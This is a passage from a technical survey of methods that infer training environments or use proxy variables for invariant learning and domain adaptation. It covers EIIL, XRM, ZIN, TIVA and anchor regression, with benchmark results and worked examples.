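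A real reference model doesn't rely only on the background, so its mistakes don't match this table exactly. But Creager and colleagues found that EIIL put most of the images from both rare groups in the same environment.

### What EIIL achieved

The table gives EIIL's original results as percentages. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, and the task is to detect the toxic ones. Its groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

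| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | With environment or group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, test accuracy | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 (GroupDRO) |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 (GroupDRO) |

On Waterbirds, EIIL closed about three-quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and GroupDRO and lost only 0.4 points of average accuracy. On ColoredMNIST, its lead over IRM was about one standard deviation across runs.

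EIIL's gain of 5.4 points on CivilComments came from balancing the two classes, so it is not evidence for environment inference. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model that led to the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and that model was a constant classifier, which makes the same prediction for every comment. Its mistakes are all the comments in the other class, so EIIL was equivalent to GroupDRO with the class labels as groups.

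Another experiment used Adult-Confounded, a set of census records in which race and sex predict income in training, but the relation reverses at test time. ERM reached 31.1% test accuracy and EIIL 78.8%. A follow-up comparison separated the effect of the IRM penalty from the effect of reweighting. EIIL scored 79.8% with the penalty and 69.2% without it, while IRM with random environments scored 17.6%.

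Without the penalty, EIIL still beats ERM because IRM averages the loss within each environment, which gives more weight to each example in the smaller environment. With the ideal Waterbirds split, each of the 240 images in environment 2 would count 19 times as much as an image in environment 1. Most of the improvement on Adult-Confounded therefore seems to come from giving the mistakes more weight. All these accuracies are optimistic because Creager and colleagues used test results to choose the settings.

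### When the reference model learns the core feature

EIIL's main weakness appeared when Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in ColoredMNIST. ERM learns whichever feature better predicts the label, which is colour when the usual 25% of labels are flipped and shape when few are. EIIL matched or beat IRM when the noise was above 20%, fell between ERM and IRM when it was between 10% and 20%, and failed below 10%, where ERM did well.

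Suppose 5% of the digits have flipped labels. A reference model that has learned shape makes mistakes on exactly those digits. The table shows how often each feature matches the label after we split the data by those mistakes.

| Part of the data | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 100% | 85% |
| Mistakes | 0% | 85% |

Colour now looks perfectly stable and shape completely unstable, so an invariant learner drops shape and uses colour, which matches the label only 10% of the time at test time. EIIL failed in the same way on MCOLOR.

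When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a classifier programmed to use only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level. The failure therefore comes from the reference model, but this fix requires knowing the style feature. In a regression experiment with an adjustable mix of core and style features, EIIL likewise worked only when the reference model relied mainly on style.

So EIIL can ruin a task that ERM would have handled well, and the pooled data don't show which case applies.

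The reference model's training time also matters. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for a single pass through the data and found that longer training gave worse environments. They suspect that ERM learns the background first, because it is easier, and the bird later. Huang and colleagues compared reference models trained for 100 and 500 steps. The longer training led to a slightly better validation score (95.8% against 94.7%) when the validation data resembled the training data, but the shorter training worked better on the shifted test data.

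### Other uses of a first model

Other methods, from the same period and later, use a first model differently. *Learning from Failure* (2020) introduces LfF, which trains a biased and a debiased network together. Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary model twice. Huang and colleagues' EDNIL assigns examples to several output layers (see the section on clustering). *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) introduces cross-risk minimization (XRM), which trains two networks to imitate each other's mistakes.

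| Method | How it makes the first model biased | What it takes from that model | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | Often stops training early | Its mistakes | Forms two environments for an invariant learner |
| LfF | Uses a loss that favours easy examples | Its loss on each example | Weights the debiased model's examples during training |
| JTT | Stops training early | Its mistakes | Gives them a fixed extra weight in a second round of training |
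| EDNIL | Lets output layers specialize | Which layer predicts each label best | Forms environments for IRM and keeps updating them |
| XRM | Replaces some labels with confident wrong predictions | The mistakes of either network | Forms groups for a method such as GroupDRO |

LfF assumes that a harmful style feature is easier to learn than the core feature. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) describes this assumption as the basis for LfF's biased network. The network minimizes the generalized cross-entropy loss

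$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where p is the probability that it gives to the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. Compared with the ordinary loss, this one multiplies each example's influence by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example that the network predicts with probability 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence, while one with probability 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network thus keeps practising on the examples that already fit its rule.

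In the debiased network's training loss, each example's weight is the biased network's loss on it divided by the sum of the two networks' losses. If the debiased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the weight is 0.77 when the biased network gives that label a probability of 0.1, and 0.13 when it gives 0.9.

Putting too much weight on the difficult examples can reverse the bias. On ColoredMNIST with q = 0.7, Creager and colleagues found that LfF had 15.0% training accuracy and 90.0% test accuracy. Shape can't predict more than 75% of the labels. Test accuracy was higher than that because the network had learned to predict the opposite of what colour suggests, which works only because the test set reverses the link between colour and label. With q close to zero, test accuracy was 30.6%.

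JTT's first stage makes the same split as EIIL's mistake-based version, but its second stage is simpler, using ordinary training with extra weight on the mistakes. The analyst has to choose that weight, usually with group-labelled validation data. Stopping the first model's training at the right moment is just as important. For methods of this type, Pezeshki and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 79% on Waterbirds with the best stopping point and 68% without early stopping.

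### EDNIL's joint training

EDNIL also starts from an ERM model, but its environments can change during training. Huang and colleagues alternate between updating the output layers and training an invariant predictor. They also penalize splits in which the invariant predictor's average loss differs between environments. This keeps features that already look stable from influencing the split, much like the removal step in HRM.

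The next table gives accuracy in per cent on each dataset's hardest test data. The task in SNLI is to predict how two sentences relate, and its hardest examples are those where the wording of the second sentence points to the wrong answer. The last column shows results for IRM with environments that Huang and colleagues built from the known style feature.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM with ideal environments |
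|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Confounded | 40.7 | 70.2 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| ColoredMNIST, 20% label noise | 21.7 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Waterbirds | 72.8 | 68.6 | 78.6 | 83.2 |
| SNLI | 52.6 | 51.7 | 54.5 | 56.9 |

Huang and colleagues found that EIIL did worse than ERM on both Waterbirds and SNLI. Their Waterbirds results aren't directly comparable with those of Creager and colleagues, because Huang's team used a smaller network and added the original validation images, which have balanced backgrounds, to the training data. But they tuned every method on data that resembled the training data, which is closer to what an analyst without group labels could do.

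EDNIL's results also varied less with the length of the initial ERM training. When Huang and colleagues weakened the link between colour and label in ColoredMNIST, EIIL's performance deteriorated, while EDNIL's stayed closer to that of IRM with ideal environments. This is good evidence that EDNIL depends less on its starting model. However, it still relies on favouring certain splits, and these would be the wrong ones for a mirrored dataset with the same pooled distribution.

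EDNIL needs the penalty that keeps environments from matching the labels. Without it, accuracy on Adult-Confounded fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, almost the same as ERM's.

### How XRM makes its networks more biased

A large network can memorize rare examples, which then no longer appear among its mistakes. ERM already classifies more than 60% of Waterbirds' worst group correctly, so a split by its mistakes could leave many of those images with the majority. XRM addresses this by judging examples that a network has not trained on:

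1. Divide the training data into random halves and train one network on each.
2. At every training step, compare each label with the prediction of the network that does not train on that example. If they differ, replace the label with the prediction with a probability that depends on the network's confidence.
3. Choose the settings that leave the most labels changed at the end of training.
4. Put an example in one environment if either network gets its original label wrong, and in the other if both get it right.

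With K classes and a predicted probability p, the chance of changing a label in step 2 is

$$\left(p-\frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1}.$$

With two classes, a network never changes the label when its confidence is 50%, and changes it 90% of the time when its confidence is 95%. If both networks rely on the background, a waterbird on land is soon labeled "landbird" in training, which makes the networks even less likely to learn about the bird. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

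They combined the two environments with the class labels to form groups and trained GroupDRO on these groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. MultiNLI has the same task as SNLI, and MetaShift and ImagenetBG contain photographs of objects in different settings.

| Dataset | Class labels as groups | Human group labels | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
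| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| ColoredMNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| ImagenetBG | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

Over all seven datasets, XRM averages 78.1% and human labels average 70.1%. ColoredMNIST accounts for the whole difference, because its original environments give GroupDRO little protection when the link between colour and label reverses. Without ColoredMNIST, the averages are 79.5% for XRM, 80.1% for human labels and 70.3% for class labels. This is still a strong result for XRM, which roughly matches human labels without using any.

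XRM's groups don't suit every training method. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded examples until all groups were the same size, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with human-labeled groups.

XRM removes the need to stop training at the right moment, but it still needs the networks to rely mainly on style. If the core feature is easier to learn, the echo chamber strengthens their reliance on that instead. Wrong labels are another risk. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that research on label noise uses confident mistakes on held-out examples to find mislabelled data. XRM could put those examples in the environment meant for rare groups, and GroupDRO would then give extra weight to fitting the wrong labels.

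### Clusters in place of mistakes

Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, use a model's internal features, not its predictions, to find conflicting examples. They train an ERM model on ColoredMNIST and group its features into eight clusters with k-means. The examples whose label is in the minority in their cluster form one environment. The other environment contains the same examples plus an equal number from the clusters' majority classes.

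On average, 99.99% of the digits in a cluster had the same colour, and 85.13% had the same label. In a cluster of green digits, the minority label is the one green digits usually don't have. The first environment therefore contains nearly the same digits that a classifier using only colour would get wrong.

IRM with these environments reached 68.0% test accuracy, compared with 16.9% for ERM. Le and colleagues found this about level with published results for EIIL and slightly better than those for IRM with the original environments. ERM on only the balanced second environment reached 65.7%, so balancing again accounts for most of the gain. IRM's advantage was clearer when they varied the colour link in the test data. Its accuracy stayed nearly constant, whereas the accuracy of ERM trained on both environments together changed with the link.

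Le and colleagues write that their method, unlike EIIL, places no restrictions on the reference model. They don't need to stop the model early, but the clusters follow colour because the model has learned colour. When colour agreed with the label in only 80% of the training images, colour purity fell to 96.25% and label purity rose to 90.65%. If the clusters followed shape completely, their minority examples would be the digits with flipped labels, and the method would fail as EIIL does. They tested the method only on ColoredMNIST and left the search for such failures to future work.

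### Learning which transformations to use

Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, do without a reference model. Their method, UAED, creates environments by transforming the data, for example by rotating digits or changing how often colour agrees with the label. Each transformation has a parameter γ, and the method learns a probability distribution Π_φ over its values while it trains the predictor θ:

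$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi_\phi}\left[R^{e(\gamma)}(\theta)\right] + \eta\,P(\theta;\Pi_\phi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_\phi\,\Vert\,\Pi_0)$$

P is the penalty from an existing method, such as IRM. The last term measures how far the learned distribution has moved from a starting distribution Π₀. Matymov and colleagues test UAED on ColoredMNIST, Waterbirds and RotatedMNIST. In RotatedMNIST, the model trains on digits rotated by 0 and 90 degrees, and the full set of rotations goes up to 180 degrees. They report better worst-case accuracy and competitive average accuracy.

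UAED can't inherit a reference model's bias, but someone must supply transformations that change the style feature and leave the core feature alone. For example, changing the link between colour and label requires knowing that colour is the problem. UAED therefore still depends on outside knowledge, but to choose the transformations rather than the reference model.

Another weakness of the objective is that UAED lowers the average loss over its environments partly by making easier ones more probable, whereas EIIL looks for environments that expose a model's faults. Suppose there are two transformations with losses of 0.2 and 0.6, equal starting probabilities and no penalty P. With β = 0.2, the best distribution gives the easier one a probability of 88%. A larger β keeps the probabilities closer to equal, so the result depends on how well the analyst chose the starting distribution.

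Matymov and colleagues prove a bound for test environments whose distribution is close to the learned one. If the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most ρ, the bound grows by √(ρ/2). In the example, a test that used only the harder transformation would have ρ = 2.1, which adds about 1.03 to the bound. The loss in the theorem lies between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 would give no information about it.

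### Environments from the model in training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, take the environments from an early stage of the model that they go on to train. After five passes of ordinary training on each real dataset, ProME averages the features of each class to get a prototype, μ. It then calculates a margin for every example, which is the similarity to the prototype of its own class minus the similarity to the other:

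$$s(x,y) = \cos(\phi(x),\mu_y)-\cos(\phi(x),\mu_{1-y})$$

A landbird on water might have a similarity of 0.5 to the landbird prototype and 0.7 to the waterbird prototype, for a margin of −0.2. ProME puts the half of the data with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in the other. It then continues training with the IRM penalty and a second penalty on differences in average loss between the two environments.

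Splitting at the median gives two environments of equal size that differ little in how often the background agrees with the label. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images have a background that conflicts with the label. Even if all of them fall in the low-margin half, the background still agrees with the label 90% of the time there, compared with 100% in the other half. Wang and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.74 for detecting these images, which implies that about 96% of them did fall in the low-margin half. The result is close to the best a median split can achieve, but far from EIIL's ideal environments, where the background agrees with the label 0% of the time in one and 100% in the other.

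Wang and colleagues compared several versions on Waterbirds to test where the environments should come from. They measured worst-group accuracy before and after refitting the last layer on validation data with group labels.

| Version | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from the model in training | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Losses from the model in training | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Margins from the model in training, no penalties | 73.0 | 90.7 |
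| Margins from a separate frozen model | 69.0 | 90.6 |

Using the model being trained instead of a separate reference model raised accuracy by about 10 points before refitting, which supports Wang and colleagues' argument that a reference model can be a poor match. The advantage disappeared after refitting. The loss worked at least as well as the margin in this comparison.

The full ProME procedure reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. It uses validation data with group labels, so these results are a poor test of environment inference. Deep feature reweighting, an existing method that refits only the last layer of an ERM model with the same kind of labels, has published results of 92.9%, 88.3% and 70.1%. The choice of environments probably doesn't explain ProME's large lead on CivilComments. In a shorter run on that dataset, versions that differed by up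 to 10 points before refitting were within 0.34 points of each other afterwards.

ProME also requires its early model to have learned the style feature. Wang and colleagues prove that conflicting examples have lower margins on average if the class prototypes differ along the style direction, and that the gap in margins is proportional to that difference. If the early model has learned only the bird, the difference is zero, and the examples with the lowest margins are birds that are hard to recognize.

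## When is other side information enough to replace the environment label?

Side information can replace the environment label if it helps us identify every style feature and tells us nothing more about the label once we know the core features. Such information is often easy to get, since cameras record the time and satellites record the location. Lin and colleagues proved that pooled inputs and labels are not enough, and built their method, ZIN, around an auxiliary variable Z of this kind. ZIN needs Z only for the training examples.

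### The ZIN objective

ZIN learns a function ρ that converts each example's z into K weights that sum to 1. The weight ρ_k(z) is the share of the example that belongs to environment k. Two photographs with the same time and place therefore get the same weights, whatever they show and whatever their labels are. The loss in environment k is

$$R_k(w,\Phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \rho_k(z_i)\,\ell\left(w(\Phi(x_i)),y_i\right).$$

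As in IRM, Φ is a representation of the input and w is a classifier shared by all environments. ZIN adds a separate classifier w_k for each environment and solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[R_k(w,\Phi)-R_k(w_k,\Phi)\right].$$

If w_k does better than w in environment k, the relation between Φ and the label differs there, and the term in brackets is positive. Training chooses ρ to split the data so that these terms are large, and it drops features from the predictor when the penalty for their instability outweighs their predictive value.

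Solving this min-max problem exactly is hard, so Lin and colleagues replace the bracketed terms with a squared gradient penalty like the one in IRMv1. They learn ρ during a period of ordinary training, then freeze it and train the predictor with the penalty. This is close to the EIIL procedure, except that ρ depends only on Z, so it cannot assign each example to an environment freely.

### Two conditions on the auxiliary variable

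Let C be the core features, S_j a single style feature and H conditional entropy. ZIN's guarantee rests on a preserving condition and a distinguishing condition:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Preserving:}\quad & H(Y\mid C,\rho(Z)) = H(Y\mid C) \quad\text{for every } \rho\\
\text{Distinguishing:}\quad & H(Y\mid S_j)-H(Y\mid S_j,\rho(Z)) \ge \kappa > 0 \quad\text{for some } \rho, \text{ for each } j
\end{aligned}
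$$

Under the preserving condition, no split based on Z helps predict the label once we know the core features. Under the distinguishing condition, at least one split changes the relation between each style feature and the label.

In the earlier two-feature example, suppose X₁ is core and Z records the environment. A predictor that uses only X₁ has a loss of 0.811 bits and no penalty. One that uses both features has a loss of 0.511 bits, but its penalty is 0.012λ because X₂ is less reliable in one environment than in the other. The environments differ so little that ZIN selects X₁ alone only if λ is above about 24.

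The proof of the guarantee follows the same reasoning. The core features incur no penalty, any set that contains a style feature incurs one, and dropping a core feature raises the ordinary loss. Lin and colleagues also assume that the predictor is flexible enough, that every feature carries some information about the label that the others lack, and that adding a feature cannot cancel a style feature's penalty. Their proof covers choosing among recorded features and extends to linear mixtures of them, but not to deep networks.

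Both conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If the preserving condition fails, even the core features incur a penalty, and a large λ makes ZIN drop some of them. If the distinguishing condition fails for some style feature, adding that feature lowers the loss without any penalty, so ZIN keeps it.

### What happens when the split is too free

EIIL can assign each example to any environment, which is equivalent to using the row number as Z and allowing any function ρ of it. Such a function can encode the label, which makes H(Y | C, ρ(Z)) zero, so the preserving condition fails unless the core features already determine the label. An ordinary variable such as a timestamp can cause the same problem. If every timestamp is unique, a flexible enough ρ can memorize the labels, so ρ has to be simple as well. Lin and colleagues use a small network with two layers of 32 units for ρ.

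They tested the conditions on simulated data in which each example has two map coordinates. The core feature matches the label 80% of the time everywhere. The style feature matches it 99.9% of the time in one half of the map and 80% in the other, and only one coordinate determines which half an example is in. The table gives accuracy in per cent over four test environments, in which the style feature matches the label between 10% and 99.9% of the time.

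| Z | Preserving | Distinguishing | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | Yes | Yes | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| The coordinate that matters | Yes | Yes | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| The other coordinate | Yes | No | 56.3 | 16.8 |
| The input features | No | Yes | 59.9 | 26.0 |
| The input features and the label | No | Yes | 71.1 | 58.9 |

When Z is the irrelevant coordinate, ZIN does no better than ERM, whose worst accuracy is 16.6%. When Z is the inputs and label, ZIN performs almost exactly like EIIL, whose worst accuracy is 58.7%.

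*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a check for constructed environments. It takes the information the environment carries about the label and subtracts the information it carries about an ERM model's predictions. A difference near zero suggests that the environment is related to the label through the inputs. This property is weaker than the preserving condition, because the inputs include the style features. It holds by construction when Z consists of the inputs, yet ZIN's worst accuracy in the table was only 26.0% in that case.

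### Results with time, place and annotations

In another simulation, Lin and colleagues used time as Z. The core feature matches the label in 80% of examples throughout. The style feature matches it in 99.9% of examples in the first half of the period and in fewer in the second. The table gives the worst percentage accuracy over the same kind of test environments.

| Method | Style matches 70% in second half | 80% | 90% |
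|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.8 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| EIIL | 49.2 | 56.4 | 59.4 |
| ZIN, with time | 75.4 | 72.8 | 64.7 |
| IRM, with the true halves | 75.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 |

ZIN nearly matches IRM without being given the point that divides the period. Both do worse when the two halves are more alike. ZIN can also outperform IRM when the environment labels divide the data too finely. In a version of the map simulation with four labelled blocks but only two distinct conditions, ZIN's worst accuracy was 78.0% and IRM's was 71.3%. Lin and colleagues found that ZIN had merged the blocks that shared a condition.

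They also tested ZIN on three real datasets. The first task is to predict the prices of houses built after 1950 from those built earlier, with the year of construction as Z. The second, based on CelebA, is to detect smiling, which they made correlate with gender in the training data, and Z consists of seven other annotations of the face. The third is to classify land cover in Africa from satellite data collected elsewhere, with location as Z. The next table includes TIVA, the method by Tan and colleagues that finds its auxiliary variables among the inputs.

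| Method | House prices, average squared error | Smiling, worst accuracy (%) | Land cover, accuracy in Africa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.476 | 47.6 | 58.3 |
| EIIL | 0.963 | 50.5 | 64.8 |
| ZIN | 0.334 | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| TIVA, selected inputs | 0.328 | 45.7 | 68.3 |
| TIVA, learned features | 0.305 | 60.3 | 68.3 |
| IRM with environments | 0.446 | 75.0 | – |

ZIN beats ERM and EIIL on all three tasks. It also beats IRM on house prices, but IRM's environments there were decades, with no evidence that decades are the right division. EIIL's error rose slightly, to 0.970, when it was given the year of construction as an extra input.

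It is less clear whether the auxiliary variables satisfied the preserving condition. Lin and colleagues advise against using any Z that is a direct cause or effect of the label. One of the seven face annotations, high cheekbones, is probably an effect of the label, because smiling lifts the cheeks. Accuracy still rose from 47.6% with one annotation to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with all seven. The gain from exposing gender may have outweighed the harm from one unsuitable variable.

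For land cover, Lin and colleagues also tried climate as Z and got 62.5%. They attribute the lower accuracy to climate being informative about the label, since it helps determine what grows in a place. But location largely determines climate, so the same objection applies to location. Location was more useful in this task, but its better result doesn't show that it satisfied the condition.

### When time and place predict the label

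Time is suitable if only the style changes over time, for example because a hospital replaces its scanner. It is unsuitable if the disease becomes more common in winter, because a patient with a shadow on the lung is more likely to have pneumonia in winter than in summer. ZIN would then penalize the shadow, even though it is the core feature, because the season adds information about the label even when we know whether there is a shadow.

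The same argument rules out the true hospital label as Z in the hospital data, because pneumonia prevalence differed so much between the hospitals. Even a perfect record of the domain can therefore be a bad Z. Lin and colleagues define core features as direct causes of the label and require that Z affect the label only through them. In the hospital graph, the disease causes the image and the hospital affects the disease directly, so the requirement fails.

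Weighting the examples so that pneumonia is equally common in every season can help. The season then no longer predicts the label, and a shadow indicates the same probability of pneumonia all year. Lin and colleagues similarly normalized house prices among houses built in the same year. Weighting by label is not enough if the sick patients differ between environments, as they do when one hospital sees mostly advanced cases. Predictions from the weighted data also need adjusting to the real prevalence before they can be used as probabilities.

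### Why a person's ID fails as an environment variable

A person's ID works for CoRe's variance penalty because two images of one person should get the same prediction. ZIN uses Z differently, to compare relations between features and labels across groups of people. If each person has only one label, a function of ID can send everyone with pneumonia to one environment and everyone else to the other. Then

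$$H(Y\mid C,\mathrm{ID}) = 0 < H(Y\mid C)$$

whenever the core features leave any doubt about the label. The preserving condition fails.

For any set of features Φ, the split by ID that maximizes the penalty makes it λH(Y | Φ), so the whole objective becomes (1 + λ)H(Y | Φ). This is smallest when the predictor uses every useful feature, including style. With a flexible ρ and the exact objective, ZIN therefore learns the same features as ERM, however large λ is.

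We could try to fix this by requiring the label to be equally common in both environments. We can test this on the earlier version of the two-feature example with two observations per person, where X₁ is core and only X₂ varies within a pair. The table gives the loss and the penalty in bits, with λ = 1.

| Features used | Loss | Penalty, any split by ID | Penalty, split by ID with balanced labels |
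|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (core) | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| X₂ (style) | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.334 |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

Balancing the labels makes the problem worse. A split can still put everyone whose core feature matches their label in one environment and everyone else in the other, which makes the core feature look completely unstable. The style feature varies within pairs, so a split by person cannot separate its matches from its mismatches as cleanly. With λ = 1, the total is 1.62 for the core feature and 0.94 for the style feature, so ZIN selects the style feature. CoRe's penalty favors the core feature on the same data because it compares observations only within pairs.

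ID could work as Z if every person appeared equally often with each label and the core features had the same relation to the label for everyone. Photographs showing each person both smiling and not smiling might come close. Even then, three photographs of one person cannot be split evenly between the two labels, and a flexible ρ could exploit such imbalances across thousands of people. A coarser variable, such as the type of camera each person uses, would reduce this risk.

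### Finding auxiliary variables among the inputs

Choosing Z requires knowing how it relates to the label. Tan and colleagues try to avoid needing this knowledge by using inputs that are independent of the label. These inputs satisfy the preserving condition under the faithfulness assumption discussed earlier, but they must also expose every style feature to satisfy the distinguishing condition.

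TIVA has two ways of finding them. For tabular data, it attaches a gate to each input and trains a model to predict the label with as few open gates as possible. The inputs with closed gates become Z. This can fail when inputs are redundant. If two sensors measure the same thing, the model needs only one, and TIVA may treat the other as independent of the label even though it predicts the label well.

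For images and other complex inputs, TIVA trains an encoder whose output should be useless for predicting the label. A second encoder receives both the input and the label, and a decoder must reconstruct the input from the two encoders' outputs. This pushes the first encoder to keep information about the input that is unrelated to the label.

In the time simulation above, the gated version of TIVA had a worst accuracy of 74.6% when the style feature matched the label 70% of the time in the second half. This is close to ZIN's 75.4%, although no one specified that TIVA should use time. When the style feature matched 90% of the time, TIVA fell to 34.8%, compared with 64.7% for ZIN. No single version of TIVA was reliable across tasks. On the smiling task, the gated version did slightly worse than ERM, while the version with learned features did much better.

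Tan and colleagues also replaced time with random noise, which is independent of the label but reveals nothing about style. With noise as Z, TIVA's worst accuracy was 26.6%, about the same as ERM's 25.8%. A useless Z does little harm, but one that predicts the label beyond what the core features predict can make the method penalize those features.

Invariance can reduce accuracy when the style feature predicts the label well. With a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time, TIVA raised accuracy from 22.7% to 69.7% where the style feature almost always indicated the wrong label, but lowered it from 96.7% to 90.4% where the style feature almost always indicated the right one. When the core feature matched the label 99.9% of the time, TIVA improved accuracy in the first case without reducing it in the second.

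### One or two noisy proxies in a linear model

Often we can record only a noisy measurement of what changes between domains. A family's income, for example, is an imperfect measure of its social circumstances. Oberst, Thams and colleagues study such proxies in linear models in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021). The hidden variable that changes between domains can affect the inputs, the label and other hidden variables, so a perfectly invariant predictor may not exist. They instead try to minimize the worst-case error under shifts of limited size.

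They start from anchor regression, an earlier method by Rothenhäusler and colleagues that requires A itself. Let R be the prediction error, and suppose A is a single number with mean zero. Anchor regression minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] + \lambda\,\frac{(\mathbb{E}[RA])^2}{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}.$$

The second term measures how much of the error can be predicted from A. This objective equals the worst expected squared error over all interventions that make the mean square of A at most (1 + λ) times its training value.

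If we replace A with a proxy W₁ = A + noise, the numerator stays the same because the noise is unrelated to R, but the denominator, E[A²], grows by the noise variance. The penalty is therefore multiplied by the reliability ratio, which is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from A. With λ = 5 and a ratio of 0.4, the method protects against 3 times the training variance instead of 6. If we knew the ratio, we could compensate by raising λ to 12.5. But Oberst and colleagues prove that we cannot in general determine the ratio from the inputs, the label and a single proxy.

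A second proxy W₂ with independent noise solves the problem. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[RW_1]\,\mathbb{E}[RW_2]}{\mathbb{E}[W_1W_2]} = \lambda\,\frac{(\mathbb{E}[RA])^2}{\mathbb{E}[A^2]},$$

because independent noise averages out of the product W₁W₂. Two readings from the same faulty instrument would not do, since they share their noise. If A has several dimensions, each proxy must respond to all of them. One proxy for income and another for smoking do not count as two proxies for both.

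A single proxy is enough if the goal is protection against arbitrarily large shifts. Under mild conditions, if the proxy W₁ cannot predict the error, then neither can A, however noisy the proxy is. The noise matters when the goal is protection against shifts of a particular size.

Oberst and colleagues tested the methods on air pollution in five Chinese cities, leaving out one season at a time and using temperature as the proxy. In 11 of the 20 combinations of city and season, cross-validation chose λ = 0, which is ordinary regression. In the other nine, the average squared error fell from 0.537 to 0.531. A targeted version that used the mean and variance of temperature in the left-out season reached 0.525 and beat ordinary regression in eight of the nine. The gains were small, but the targeted version never raised the error by more than 0.001.

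### Adapting to a shift in a hidden group

If a hidden variable changes both the inputs and the label, the best prediction for the same image can differ between hospitals. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, therefore adapt the predictor to each new hospital instead of looking for one that works everywhere. They assume that patients belong to hidden subgroups U. The share of each subgroup changes between the source p and the target q, but everything within a subgroup stays the same. Then

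$$q(Y\mid x) \propto \sum_u p(Y\mid x,u)\,p(u\mid x)\,\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}.$$

Suppose patients with a certain image have a 90% chance of disease in subgroup 1 and a 20% chance in subgroup 2. At the source, subgroup 1 makes up 10% of all patients and 10% of those with this image, so the right prediction is 27%. If subgroup 1 makes up 90% of patients at the target, it also makes up 90% of those with this image, and the right prediction is 83%.

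To use the formula without observing U, the method needs two kinds of side information at the source. One is a proxy W, such as the region where a patient lives. The other is a set of concepts, such as a doctor's summary, through which the image relates to the label within each subgroup. The method identifies the subgroups, up to their names, from how these variables vary together. It then uses unlabelled images from the target to determine how common each subgroup is there.

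The assumptions are demanding. Within a subgroup, the proxy must be independent of everything else, and the summary must contain everything in the image that matters for the label. Both the proxy and the image need at least as many distinct values as there are subgroups. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions usually can't be tested because the subgroup U is hidden.

In the simulation, subgroup 1 grew from 10% of the population at the source to 90% at the target. An unadapted model's AUC fell from 0.956 at the source to 0.686 at the target. The adapted model reached 0.813, or 0.917 when adapted with the true subgroups. The AUC fell to 0.327 under a standard correction that assumes P(Y | X) stays the same and weights the source examples so that their inputs resemble the target's.

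### Skipping the hidden variable

In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) look for a bridge function h instead of recovering the subgroups. This function assigns a number to each proxy value so that the average of these numbers within a subgroup equals that subgroup's average label.

In the example above, suppose the proxy is 1 for 80% of subgroup 1 and 30% of subgroup 2. The bridge must satisfy

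$$0.8\,h(1)+0.2\,h(0)=0.9,\qquad 0.3\,h(1)+0.7\,h(0)=0.2,$$

which gives h(1) = 1.18 and h(0) = −0.22. At the target, 75% of patients with this image have a proxy value of 1, so the prediction is 0.75 × 1.18 − 0.25 × 0.22 = 0.83, as before. We need only the share of proxy values at the target, not the subgroups. In practice the equations involve observed distributions, and h can also depend on the concepts. If the proxy barely distinguishes the subgroups, the values of h become extreme and small errors in the shares matter a lot.

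One version of the method requires unlabelled target data with both the proxy and the concepts. A multi-domain version does not need concepts, but it requires several labelled source domains, so it does not solve the problem of a missing domain label. It needs at least as many source domains as U has values, and if U is continuous, no finite number is enough in general.

Tsai and colleagues tested both versions on chest X-rays, with an artificial shift in the link between the patient's sex and the absence of a radiological finding. They used the radiology report as the concept and the patient's age as the proxy. Adaptation with concepts recovered much of the lost performance, but the multi-domain version, with two source domains, did not beat comparable models that used only source data. The result with concepts is less useful than it looks because the labels came from the same radiology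 reports, so a hospital that can supply the reports can probably supply the labels too.

### Fewer or weaker proxies

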